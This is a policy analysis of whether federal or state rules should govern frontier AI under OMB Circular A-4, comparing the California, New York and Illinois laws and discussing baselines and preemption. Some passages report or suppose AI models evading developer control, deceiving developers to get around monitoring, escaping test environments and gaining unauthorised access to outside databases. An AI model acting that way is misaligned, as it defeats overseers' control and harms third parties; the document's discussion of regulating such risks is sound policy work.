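# Federal or State Rules for Frontier AI: Making the Comparison under Circular A-4

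## What Circular A-4 asks about state regulation

Circular A-4 is guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how federal agencies should analyse the costs and benefits of the rules they propose. It applies to all fields of federal regulation. In one short passage, OMB tells agencies to consider whether state governments could handle a problem themselves and, if a federal rule would be better, whether state rules on the same subject should remain in force.

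That question is now a practical one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train these models. Current laws and bills identify these companies by their use of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Lawmakers worry mainly about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. Congress and the White House have tried several times to preempt (displace) state AI laws. Both sides make claims about costs and benefits, and Circular A-4 is the federal government's standard for testing such claims.

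### What goes into a regulatory analysis

In a regulatory analysis, an agency sets out the need for a rule, the alternatives to it, and the costs and benefits of each. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 has required agencies to assess their major rules this way since 1993, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

The agency proposing the rule writes the analysis, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a branch of OMB, reviews it. Clark (2025), then acting head of OIRA, laid out the steps in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*. A senior official at the agency first checks the draft rule against Circular A-4 and other requirements. The agency then sends OIRA a complete package, including a federalism analysis where one is due. OIRA passes it to other agencies and White House offices and generally has up to 90 days to finish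 its review. The agency may not publish a significant rule until the review ends. If the analysis is poor or doesn't justify the rule, the head of OIRA can send the draft back with a letter, which OIRA generally makes public.

In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, two former OIRA officials, Graham and Noe (2026), defend this arrangement, arguing that an agency devoted to one mission is prone to "tunnel vision". An agency that wants a national rule has little reason to dwell on what the states already do well, so it is the reviewer's job to ask about it.

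To show that a rule is needed, the agency normally has to identify a market failure, such as a harm that a company's product causes to people who never bought it. Clark warned agencies not to assume that such a failure exists or that a single rule would correct it. Agencies should also ask whether existing regulation helped create the problem. If the analyst can find no market failure but the estimates still show a net benefit, Clark advised treating the result with suspicion, because the analysis may omit a cost or rely on an implausible assumption.

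The alternatives can differ in strictness or in the provisions they combine. For each one, the agency counts effects on everyone in society, including effects it cannot express in dollars. In one of Clark's examples, which closely fits AI legislation, a rule makes companies publish information about their safety practices. The rule protects nobody by itself, but it may lead companies to adopt better practices. An analyst who credits the rule with the resulting safety must also count the cost of those practices.

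Three terms carry most of the work:

- The *baseline* is the best forecast of the world without the proposed federal rule. Every option is measured against it.
- *Net benefits* are an option's benefits minus its costs, both counted as changes from the baseline.
- *Break-even analysis* finds how large an unmeasured benefit or cost would have to be for an option's net benefit to come out at zero.

Analysts can use break-even analysis when they cannot estimate a benefit with confidence. Suppose a rule costs $20 million a year, and its only benefit is a lower chance of an accident that would do $1 billion in damage. The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of that accident by two percentage points. The analyst can then judge whether a reduction of that size is believable without knowing the true reduction.

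Agencies give less weight to effects in later years, discounting them at 7% and again at 3% a year and reporting both results. Avoiding a $1 billion loss ten years from now is worth about $508 million today at 7% and $744 million at 3%, so the choice of rate can decide whether a rule against a distant catastrophe passes a cost-benefit test. Analysts following the 2003 text also focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately.

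### The passage on the states

OMB's advice on state regulation is in the part of the 2003 text on the need for regulation. In a heading there, OMB asks the agency to show that a rule "at the Federal Level Is the Best Way to Solve the Problem". Even where a market has clearly failed, OMB says the analyst should consider other remedies "before turning to Federal regulation", including antitrust enforcement, product liability suits and compensation schemes. Product liability is mostly state law, so a federal statute that displaced state law broadly enough could remove one of these remedies.

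Circular A-4 says that problems that spill across state lines are "probably best addressed" by federal regulation. OMB's example is acid rain, whose ingredients travel a long way through the air before they fall. More local problems may be better left to local authorities, even if many places have them. Potholes, for example, do not need a federal rule just because forty states have them. What matters is whether one state's action or inaction affects people elsewhere, which economists call a spillover. Frontier AI raises that possibility because developers offer the same model to customers across the country.

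OMB also identifies two advantages of leaving matters to the states, which it says can be substantial. People in different regions may want different things, and state rules can reflect that. States can also experiment and learn from one another's policies, and they may compete to find the best one. The first advantage applies only where preferences vary by region. They may well vary on whether teenagers should use chatbots. They seem less likely to vary on whether a model should help someone kill 50 people, although voters in different states could still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. Experimentation can be useful even where preferences are the same, provided that states try different policies and someone examines the results.

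Duplicative rules cost money, which is a reason to favor federal regulation. A company that operates in many states may have to meet a different requirement in each, and OMB notes that the added compliance cost may exceed the benefits of that variety. This is usually called the patchwork cost: what a company spends on complying with several differing laws beyond what it would spend on one equally demanding law. Removing a strict duty altogether also saves a company money, but that saving comes from weaker regulation and would arise even if only one state had a law. People who argue about AI preemption often conflate this saving with the saving from ending the patchwork.

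In the sentence that matters most for preemption, Circular A-4 says that where federal regulation is clearly appropriate to deal with interstate commerce, the agency should try to examine whether it would be more efficient to "retain or reduce" state and local regulation. OMB adds that the local benefits of a state's rule may not justify the national costs of a fragmented system.

Under Circular A-4, an agency first finds that a federal rule is warranted and only then asks what should happen to the state rules. A moratorium, meaning a ban for a set period on making or enforcing state AI laws, may come with no federal duties. In that form, it skips the finding that OMB requires before the question about state rules. An analyst could still assess such a ban with the Circular's general method, but the passage on the states gives the ban no particular support.

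The other is the pairing of local benefits with national costs, which fits a state rule whose benefits stop at the state's border. If a developer responds to California's law by making a model safer for every customer in the country, the analyst should count the benefits as national too.

Finally, OMB asks agencies to consider trade. Aligning American rules with foreign ones may require a strong federal role, and agencies should check whether new rules could act as barriers to imports. For frontier AI, trade somewhat favors federal regulation, since foreign governments negotiate with the federal government rather than with states. But it does little to settle which level of government should write any particular safety duty.

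The passage sets no presumption for or against state regulation. It uses the words "may", "can" and "probably", and its final instruction on the states is to consider reducing state and local rulemaking as well as expanding it. OMB did set a presumption in the next passage of the 2003 text, headed "The Presumption Against Economic Regulation", which demands particularly strong proof from an agency that wants to control prices, or the entry of new firms, in a competitive market.

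OMB also gave no method for weighing the five considerations against one another. Compliance costs are measured in dollars, but the value of watching New York and California try different reporting rules has no dollar figure until somebody estimates it. An agency could discuss all five considerations, favor either federal or state rules, and still have followed the passage exactly.

The rest of Circular A-4 provides a way to weigh the considerations for and against state regulation. An analyst can count each as a cost or benefit relative to the baseline, and use break-even analysis for those that can't be given a dollar value. To decide whether state experiments are worth keeping, the analyst can ask how much the lessons from them would have to be worth each year to outweigh the cost of letting the patchwork of state rules continue.

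### The 2003 text, its replacement and its return

OMB wrote a "best practices" document in 1996, issued it as guidance in 2000 and reaffirmed it in 2001. *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Bolten, 2003), the memorandum that introduced the Circular on September 17, 2003, describes the Circular as a refinement of that document. OMB and the president's Council of Economic Advisers drafted the Circular together, and it went through public comment, outside peer review and review by other agencies. It stayed in place for twenty years.

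The Biden administration replaced the 2003 circular. OMB published a draft revision on April 6, 2023, and announced the final version that November (OMB 2023). Most of the argument was about subjects other than state regulation, such as discount rates, extra weight for effects on poorer people, and counting effects abroad. The advice on the states also changed. In *Circular A-4*, Hay and Xie (2023) compared the draft with the 2003 text and found the draft's advice less deferential to state and local governments.

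The 2003 text told analysts that they *should* consider other remedies before federal regulation, but the draft said only that it "can be informative" to consider them, in addition to a federal rule or instead of one. Both versions mentioned regional preferences, experimentation and the cost of duplicative rules. The draft said more about how state regulation can fail. States might be able to address a problem but do it poorly, in which case federal action might be the best approach. They might also enter a "race to the bottom", each weakening its rules for fear of losing business to the others. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the final version kept this lower deference to the states.

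The final version also added a section on pilot projects and "learning through variation", which encouraged agencies with the time and money to test regulatory alternatives before choosing one. The 2003 text gives experimentation as a reason to leave a subject to the states. If a federal agency can run its own experiments, as the 2023 addition suggests, the states' advantage as a testing ground is somewhat smaller.

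The 2023 revision applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to ordinary final rules only from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, the White House (2025) issued Executive Order 14192, which required OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the text of September 17, 2003. OMB did so in memorandum M-25-15, dated February 12.

Susan Dudley, who once led OIRA, called the revocation "the right thing to do" in E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*. Cordes (2026) took a middle position in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. As one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, he had criticised parts of it, including the default discount rate of 1.7%. He still finds the 2003 text useful but thinks OMB could have improved it. The wording on the states has changed twice in two years, but very few people have argued about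 it. It is not among Cordes's main concerns, or among the nine Biden-era changes that Graham and Noe examine for signs that a later president might bring them back.

The 2003 text therefore applies. OMB's list of 2026 memoranda, as of June 24, includes none that amends it, and no new draft has appeared. For frontier AI, reinstating the 2003 text loses little in practice. An agency that believes the states are racing to the bottom or neglecting a danger can still argue this when explaining the need for a rule, but it can no longer cite a sentence from OMB in support.

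### When an agency would have to answer

Circular A-4 applies to federal agencies but not to Congress. If Congress passes a moratorium on state AI laws, no agency has to write a regulatory analysis first, and OIRA has nothing to review. The circular's question about state regulation formally arises only when an agency has authority to regulate and proposes to use it.

Until recently, some of the agencies most likely to act were not subject to OIRA review. President Trump's Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, extended that review to the independent regulatory agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission. His later Executive Order 14365 gave both commissions tasks concerning state AI laws. As Clark explains, a "regulatory action" includes a notice of inquiry and most guidance documents as well as a formal rule, so a commission could not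 avoid OIRA review just by calling its position a policy statement.

Circular A-4 does not always apply in full to actions that OIRA reviews. OIRA can treat an action as significant because it raises serious federalism issues, which a rule displacing state law very likely would. The Circular applies more formally when the effects may reach $100 million in a year, or when the action may materially harm the economy, public safety or state governments, among other things. A rule for a handful of frontier developers might cost them less than $100 million a year, but benefits also count towards the threshold. A rule that cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by ten percentage points would reach it through an expected benefit of $100 million a year. OIRA might also judge that preemption materially harms state governments. If the effects exceed $1 billion a year, the agency must also provide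 a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty.

Courts also press agencies to consider costs and alternatives. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency acted unreasonably when it refused to consider cost in deciding whether to regulate. In 2026, a federal court in Texas struck down an FTC rule on merger filings, in part because the commission had neglected less burdensome alternatives. Graham and Noe go further and argue that *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, makes benefit-cost analysis necessary. They acknowledge a possible bias, having worked at OIRA from 2001 to 2006, and the only support they have in the *Loper Bright* opinion is two citations of *Michigan*. The lower-court rulings they list are better evidence. An agency that displaced state AI laws without considering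 whether to keep them would run a real risk of losing in court.

*Loper Bright* also bears on an agency's authority to displace state law. An agency can do so only within the power Congress has given it, and judges now decide for themselves how far that power extends. A commission relying on a statute that predates frontier AI would have to persuade them that the best reading of the statute grants this authority.

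A new statute could settle that, and might settle preemption as well. If an act expressly displaces state law or expressly protects stricter state laws, the agency that writes the implementing rules has no choice on the point. Rulemakings under the proposed FRONTIER Act would have to follow whatever its text provides about the states.

Even then, the agency has to write an analysis. Clark tells agencies to measure the first rule under a new statute against a world without the statute, so that the figures include the effects of the act itself. An agency with some discretion should show how much it has, either by estimating each provision separately or by adding a second comparison against a world in which the statute is already in place. The choice of baseline makes a large difference for AI preemption. The analysis would count the costs and savings of losing California's law if the baseline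 excludes the statute, but it would show no effect from that loss if the baseline includes the statute, because California's law would already be gone.

An agency may also analyse alternatives that current law does not allow. Clark notes that such analysis "might eventually help inform" changes to the statute. Congressional staff can do this analysis earlier, before the text of a bill settles the choice, and compare every option, including those an agency would later have no power to choose.

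## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three states have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. As of early December 2026, only California's is in force. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027, so no company has yet had to obey more than one at a time. The laws share most of their wording, so a company that writes one safety framework for all three states pays for it roughly once. A duty that only Illinois imposes, however, adds its full cost to the total.

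### Signatures and starting dates

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2026.

New York enacted its frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and then replaced nearly all of it within months. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the signing of the original act on December 19, 2025, in a release listed in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) calls it the final version. The Assembly's copy of the bill, *An Act to amend the general business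 law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), repeals the original article, replaces it with one that closely follows California's law, and moves the starting date from 90 days after enactment to January 1, 2027. The codified version, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), has the same date. Commentary on the RAISE Act from before spring 2026 therefore describes the repealed version.

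Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. It made Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require outside audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the duties begin on January 1, 2027, but companies have until January 1, 2028, to meet the safety framework and audit requirements, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

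California, New York and Illinois are the only states in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published in late October. Virginia came closest to being a fourth. Its legislature considered licensing independent organisations to check AI models, but the act it passed, SB 384, only orders a study of the idea, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports. Many other state AI laws deal with chatbots, hiring or deepfakes, so they don't belong in this comparison.

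### Who has to comply, and for which risks

All three legislatures set the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 training operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to a model. A *large* frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Most duties fall on large developers. Smaller developers must publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking a fine under that clause.

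The definitions of catastrophic risk match almost word for word. Besides the toll of more than 50 people or $1 billion, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model has done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
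- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The laws also do not cover risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful federal government activity.

New York's act has slightly narrower coverage. It exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and academic research at accredited colleges in the state. It also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, though this condition excludes few models sold over the internet.

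California and Illinois also barred their cities and counties from regulating the same subject, and Congress now faces the same question about the states. California displaced local rules adopted since January 1, 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### The duties side by side

The three laws use "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table lists the duties in the enacted texts. For California, it uses the copy in *SB 53* (2025) from GovBuddy, a legislative tracking service. "Same" means that one piece of work should satisfy every state, and "Details differ" means that all three states impose the duty but on different terms.

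| Duty or power | California | New York | Illinois | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | In force since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Same, apart from dates |
| Transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Details differ |
| Summaries of risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Details differ |
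| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Details differ |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Same |
| No misleading statements on catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 2028 | One state |
| Ownership filing and share of the state's costs | No | Every two years | Every year | Two states |
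| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes | Two states |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Details differ |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | No | Yes | No | One state |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Details differ |

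Each law centers on a safety framework in which a large developer describes how it handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the precautions it then takes, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using those models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

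None of the states tells a company where to set its thresholds, but each can penalise it for breaking the company's own framework, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise little. Small differences in wording may also matter. California and Illinois require a description of how the company "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one "in detail" of how the company "handles" it. A company could probably satisfy California by covering all ten subjects in a few pages, but New York's regulator would have better grounds to reject such a brief document.

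Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report when it releases a model. The report lists basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies can put this information in the model card or system card, the technical description that many already publish at release, so the added work may be small.

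A developer can meet the incident-reporting deadlines in all three states by filing every report within 72 hours, the shortest deadline. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. The remaining difference is paperwork, because the developer must send the same facts to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office in New York, and both the agency and the attorney general in Illinois.

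Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours may well cost money, since staff have to investigate faster. But most of that cost comes from the stricter deadline, so a single national law with a 72-hour deadline would impose it too.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the Illinois audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the company has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. A single national law as demanding as Illinois's would also require this audit, so the fee is not part of the patchwork cost. If Congress displaced the Illinois law and required no audit, avoiding the fee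 would be a stringency saving, meaning money saved through weaker regulation.

The audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is also narrow. The auditor checks compliance only with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could therefore get a clean report. The duty to report incidents is in another section, outside the audit's stated scope.

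Ownership filings are a clearer case of duplication. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without a current ownership statement on file. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The two states require nearly the same information, but Illinois requires renewal every year and New York every two years. Each state charges developers for the cost of administering its law and may impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing.

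California's and Illinois's acts include whistleblower rules, but New York's does not. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities, or certain people within the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Under California's SB 53, an employee can sue and recover lawyers' fees. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

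In both acts, however, a "covered employee" is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility in California. Other staff there can still rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact. Illinois legislators went a little further by amending their general statute to protect any employee who reports a violation of the AI act in good faith.

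In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and a $3 million fine is at most 0.6%. A court could add up fines for several violations, but fines alone seem unlikely to persuade a company to delay an important model. Bad publicity or the prospect of stricter laws might persuade it.

New York's regulator can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as what a company must disclose after an incident. Regulators in California and Illinois don't have this power, so new duties of that kind need a new statute there. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it only makes recommendations to the legislature. New York's requirements could therefore become less similar to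 those of the other two states without a vote by New York's legislature.

### When a state accepts compliance with a federal rule

Each law has a clause that lets a company comply by following an equivalent federal standard. The scope of these clauses varies more than almost anything else in the three laws.

California's provision covers only incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate, by regulation, a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must set incident reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any report to California. A developer that declares to the office that it intends to follow the federal standard complies with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard. If it fails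 to meet the standard, it violates SB 53. California can therefore enforce designated federal guidance, even if it is voluntary, against a developer that has declared its intent to follow it.

The clause does not cover the safety framework, the transparency report or the summaries of internal risk. A developer must still meet California's requirements for those, whatever it files with the federal government, unless federal law displaces the state's. The one other concession to federal law of practical importance in SB 53 is that it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. When the Department of Technology reviews definitions each year, it must also align with any federal definition, as far as that fits the law's purposes.

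New York legislators copied California's reporting clause and added a condition. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer that reports under a federal standard must send New York a copy of each incident report at the same time. The state therefore gets the same information without making the developer write a second report.

Illinois gives developers more credit for following federal standards, but on stricter conditions. Its agency must designate any federal standard that qualifies, without a formal regulation. A developer that follows a designated standard counts as complying with the whole act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. To qualify, the standard must match or exceed Illinois's incident reporting requirements, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits at least as demanding as the state's.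 A federal standard that did not require audits would therefore not qualify, even for incident reporting alone.

The deadline for reporting incidents could also be an obstacle. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require audits but give companies 15 days to report an incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York and Illinois might well decide that 15 days is not equivalent to 72 hours, and in Illinois that one difference could block recognition for the whole act.

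When he signed the bill, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. Under Section 17 of the Illinois law, a strict enough federal standard could remove much of the duplication between federal and state rules without displacing any state law. But if the federal standard did not require ownership filings, a company would have little basis for claiming that complying with it satisfied the state filing requirement.

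### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but California has not yet had to publish any figures on how the law is working. On January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services begins publishing yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general begins doing the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first incident summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. All three states exempt the incident reports themselves from public records requests. Because SB 53 covers so few companies, California may also have to keep its incident summary vague to avoid revealing which company reported what.

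Outsiders can see whether a company has posted a framework, whether it covers the ten subjects and whether a transparency report came out with the latest model. They can't see whether staff follow the framework, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. They also can't conclude from a published framework that the law caused it. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law added a requirement to keep publishing frameworks in a fixed form and a penalty for developers that break their own commitments.

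*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists three choices that California still faces in carrying out SB 53: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. Although the report is favorable to SB 53, it concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

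Events in 2026 exposed a gap in that second area. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Yet SB 53 did not cover the hack involving OpenAI that became public this year, as Pho (2026) reported in September in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Such a result is easy to understand given the definition of a "critical safety incident," which has four parts. Two require death or bodily injury, one from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the other from loss of control. A third requires that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.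 Suppose a model escapes from a test environment and copies another company's customer records, doing $20 million of damage but injuring nobody. The developer would not have to report this unless the model had also deceived it in the way the fourth part describes.

New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition of a reportable incident as California, so all three laws have the same gap. The shared wording lowers the estimated cost of compliance, because a company needs only one procedure for deciding what to report. But the second and third laws add little protection against incidents that the first one misses. New York's regulator could perhaps use its rulemaking power to require reports of these incidents, while California and Illinois would need to amend their statutes.

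Some of the pressure to strengthen California's rules came from the industry. In August, OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of a tougher bill that he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

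He also signed two bills on independent assessment of AI, and his order told agencies to implement them quickly. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. California is therefore building up a supply of auditors, though SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers to hire one.

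The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. In the announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The announcement is a political document that sharply criticizes President Trump, and it doesn't list the incidents, but its proposals are specific. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, widen incident reporting, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

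These recommendations are not yet law. If California adopts them, several entries in the table will change. Companies would have to meet state-written standards, which neither New York nor Illinois requires, and the reporting rules that now match would diverge.

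## Forecasting what happens without a federal rule

For frontier AI, the baseline is a forecast of what state legislatures, courts and developers will do over the next several years if the federal government adds no new rule.

The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, lists four things that Circular A-4 tells agencies to consider in a baseline: how the market will evolve, outside changes that affect costs and benefits, upcoming rules from the agency or other governments, and how far companies comply with existing rules. An analyst should therefore include state laws in the baseline, but not assume that every company obeys them.

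When more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice matters a good deal, OMB advises agencies to consider using several. The example in the 2003 text is a 1998 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on the disposal of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. EPA compared the new rule with a literal reading of the old rule, and separately with the old rule as officials were applying it.

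Whittington, an economist who commented on the 2023 revision, proposed that analysts routinely use several baselines that change over time, partly because an analyst who reports only one can choose it strategically. Some agencies have fallen short of the Circular's existing guidance. The Mercatus Center scored 72 agency analyses and found that the baseline was unclear or missing in four, and that agencies asserted it without evidence in another 15.

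### Why state laws belong in the baseline

Suppose, using invented figures, that a federal rule makes frontier developers do safety work that costs $50 million a year and prevents $80 million a year in expected harm. Against a baseline with no state laws, the rule has a net benefit of $30 million a year. Now suppose state laws already require part of that work, and that part costs $30 million a year and prevents $60 million in expected harm. The federal rule then adds only $20 million in costs and $20 million in benefits, so it breaks even. Leaving state laws out of the baseline overstates both the costs and the benefits of a federal rule that repeats their requirements.

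The same omission hides all the effects of a moratorium. If the baseline contains no state laws, a ban on enforcing them appears to have no costs or benefits. When the baseline includes those laws, the ban in this example saves developers $30 million but gives up $60 million in protection.

EPA had to account for an earlier California standard when it regulated formaldehyde, an irritant gas and carcinogen that escapes from the glue in plywood, particleboard and fiberboard. California adopted emission limits in 2007. Congress wrote matching limits into federal law in 2010, and EPA issued the rule implementing them in December 2016. By then many mills were already making panels that met California's limits.

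EPA included California's rule in the baseline of its economic analysis. A mill already within the limits did not have to change its glue again, so EPA did not count the cost of that change, or the cleaner air it produced, as effects of the federal rule. The remaining costs fell on producers and importers that had not yet met the limits, and on companies facing federal duties that California did not impose, such as certification for some makers of laminated panels. EPA estimated costs of roughly $38 million to $83 million a year and measurable benefits of $64 million to $186 million, both at a 3% discount rate.

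If 100 mills must each spend $1 million a year to meet the limits, and 80 already do so because of California's rules, the federal limits add $20 million a year in costs rather than $100 million. The health benefits also shrink, though not necessarily by the same proportion, since the other 20 mills may make the dirtiest panels.

State law probably accounts for even more of the baseline in frontier AI than it did in composite wood. A mill can make low-emission panels for California and cheaper ones for Ohio, but when a developer tests a model before release to comply with California law, the test also covers the model it sells in Ohio. A federal rule that copied California's duties would therefore add little protection, unless some developers fall outside the state laws or ignore them.

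### Three forecasts of state law

The baseline should exclude a federal statute that displaces state law, because when Congress is considering such a statute, it is the option under study. The baseline should account for court rulings, funding threats and changes in state policy. These lead to three plausible forecasts, and the estimated effects of a federal rule differ among them.

| Baseline | A federal rule copying the duties that states share | Displacing state laws |
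|---|---|---|
| Today's three laws persist | Adds little cost and little protection | Removes the three laws, including the Illinois audit |
| More states legislate | Adds even less | Saves the most money and gives up the most protection |
| State laws fall or weaken | Adds the most cost and the most protection | Has little left to remove |

**Today's three laws persist.** Even if no legislature acts again, costs will rise on a known schedule. New York's duties and most of Illinois's begin in January 2027, and Illinois's audit requirement begins a year later. Projecting 2026 costs forward would miss most of this increase.

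Compliance is harder to forecast because California has published no figures on it. Analysts can follow EPA's approach to PCBs and run the analysis twice, once assuming full compliance and once assuming that developers publish the required documents but change little about how they work. Under the second assumption, the state laws cost less and protect less, so a federal rule could change more.

The baseline also needs a forecast of the danger. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how quickly the danger can change. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House, which until then had firmly favored deregulation, briefly explored government review of such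 models before release. An analyst who in 2025 had estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack would have had to revise that estimate within months. If the danger grows, any state or federal law that reduces it becomes more valuable.

**More states legislate.** Counts of all state AI bills are a poor guide to how much states are legislating on frontier models. Goodwin's *Congress State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) gives more than 1,500 bills under consideration this year, covering AI of every kind. Early in the session, *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) listed eight frontier-model bills in six states: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. It also included frontier models among the subjects under consideration in at least a dozen states, so eight is a minimum. Even 30 frontier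 bills would be only 2% of Goodwin's total.

Few of these bills become law. Of the six states, only Illinois has enacted a frontier law, and that law, SB 315, was not one of the eight bills. Governors signed two frontier laws in 2025 and one in 2026. If one or two more states enact one each year, there would be six to nine such laws by the end of 2029. Three laws are very little to extrapolate from, so an analyst should test a wider range.

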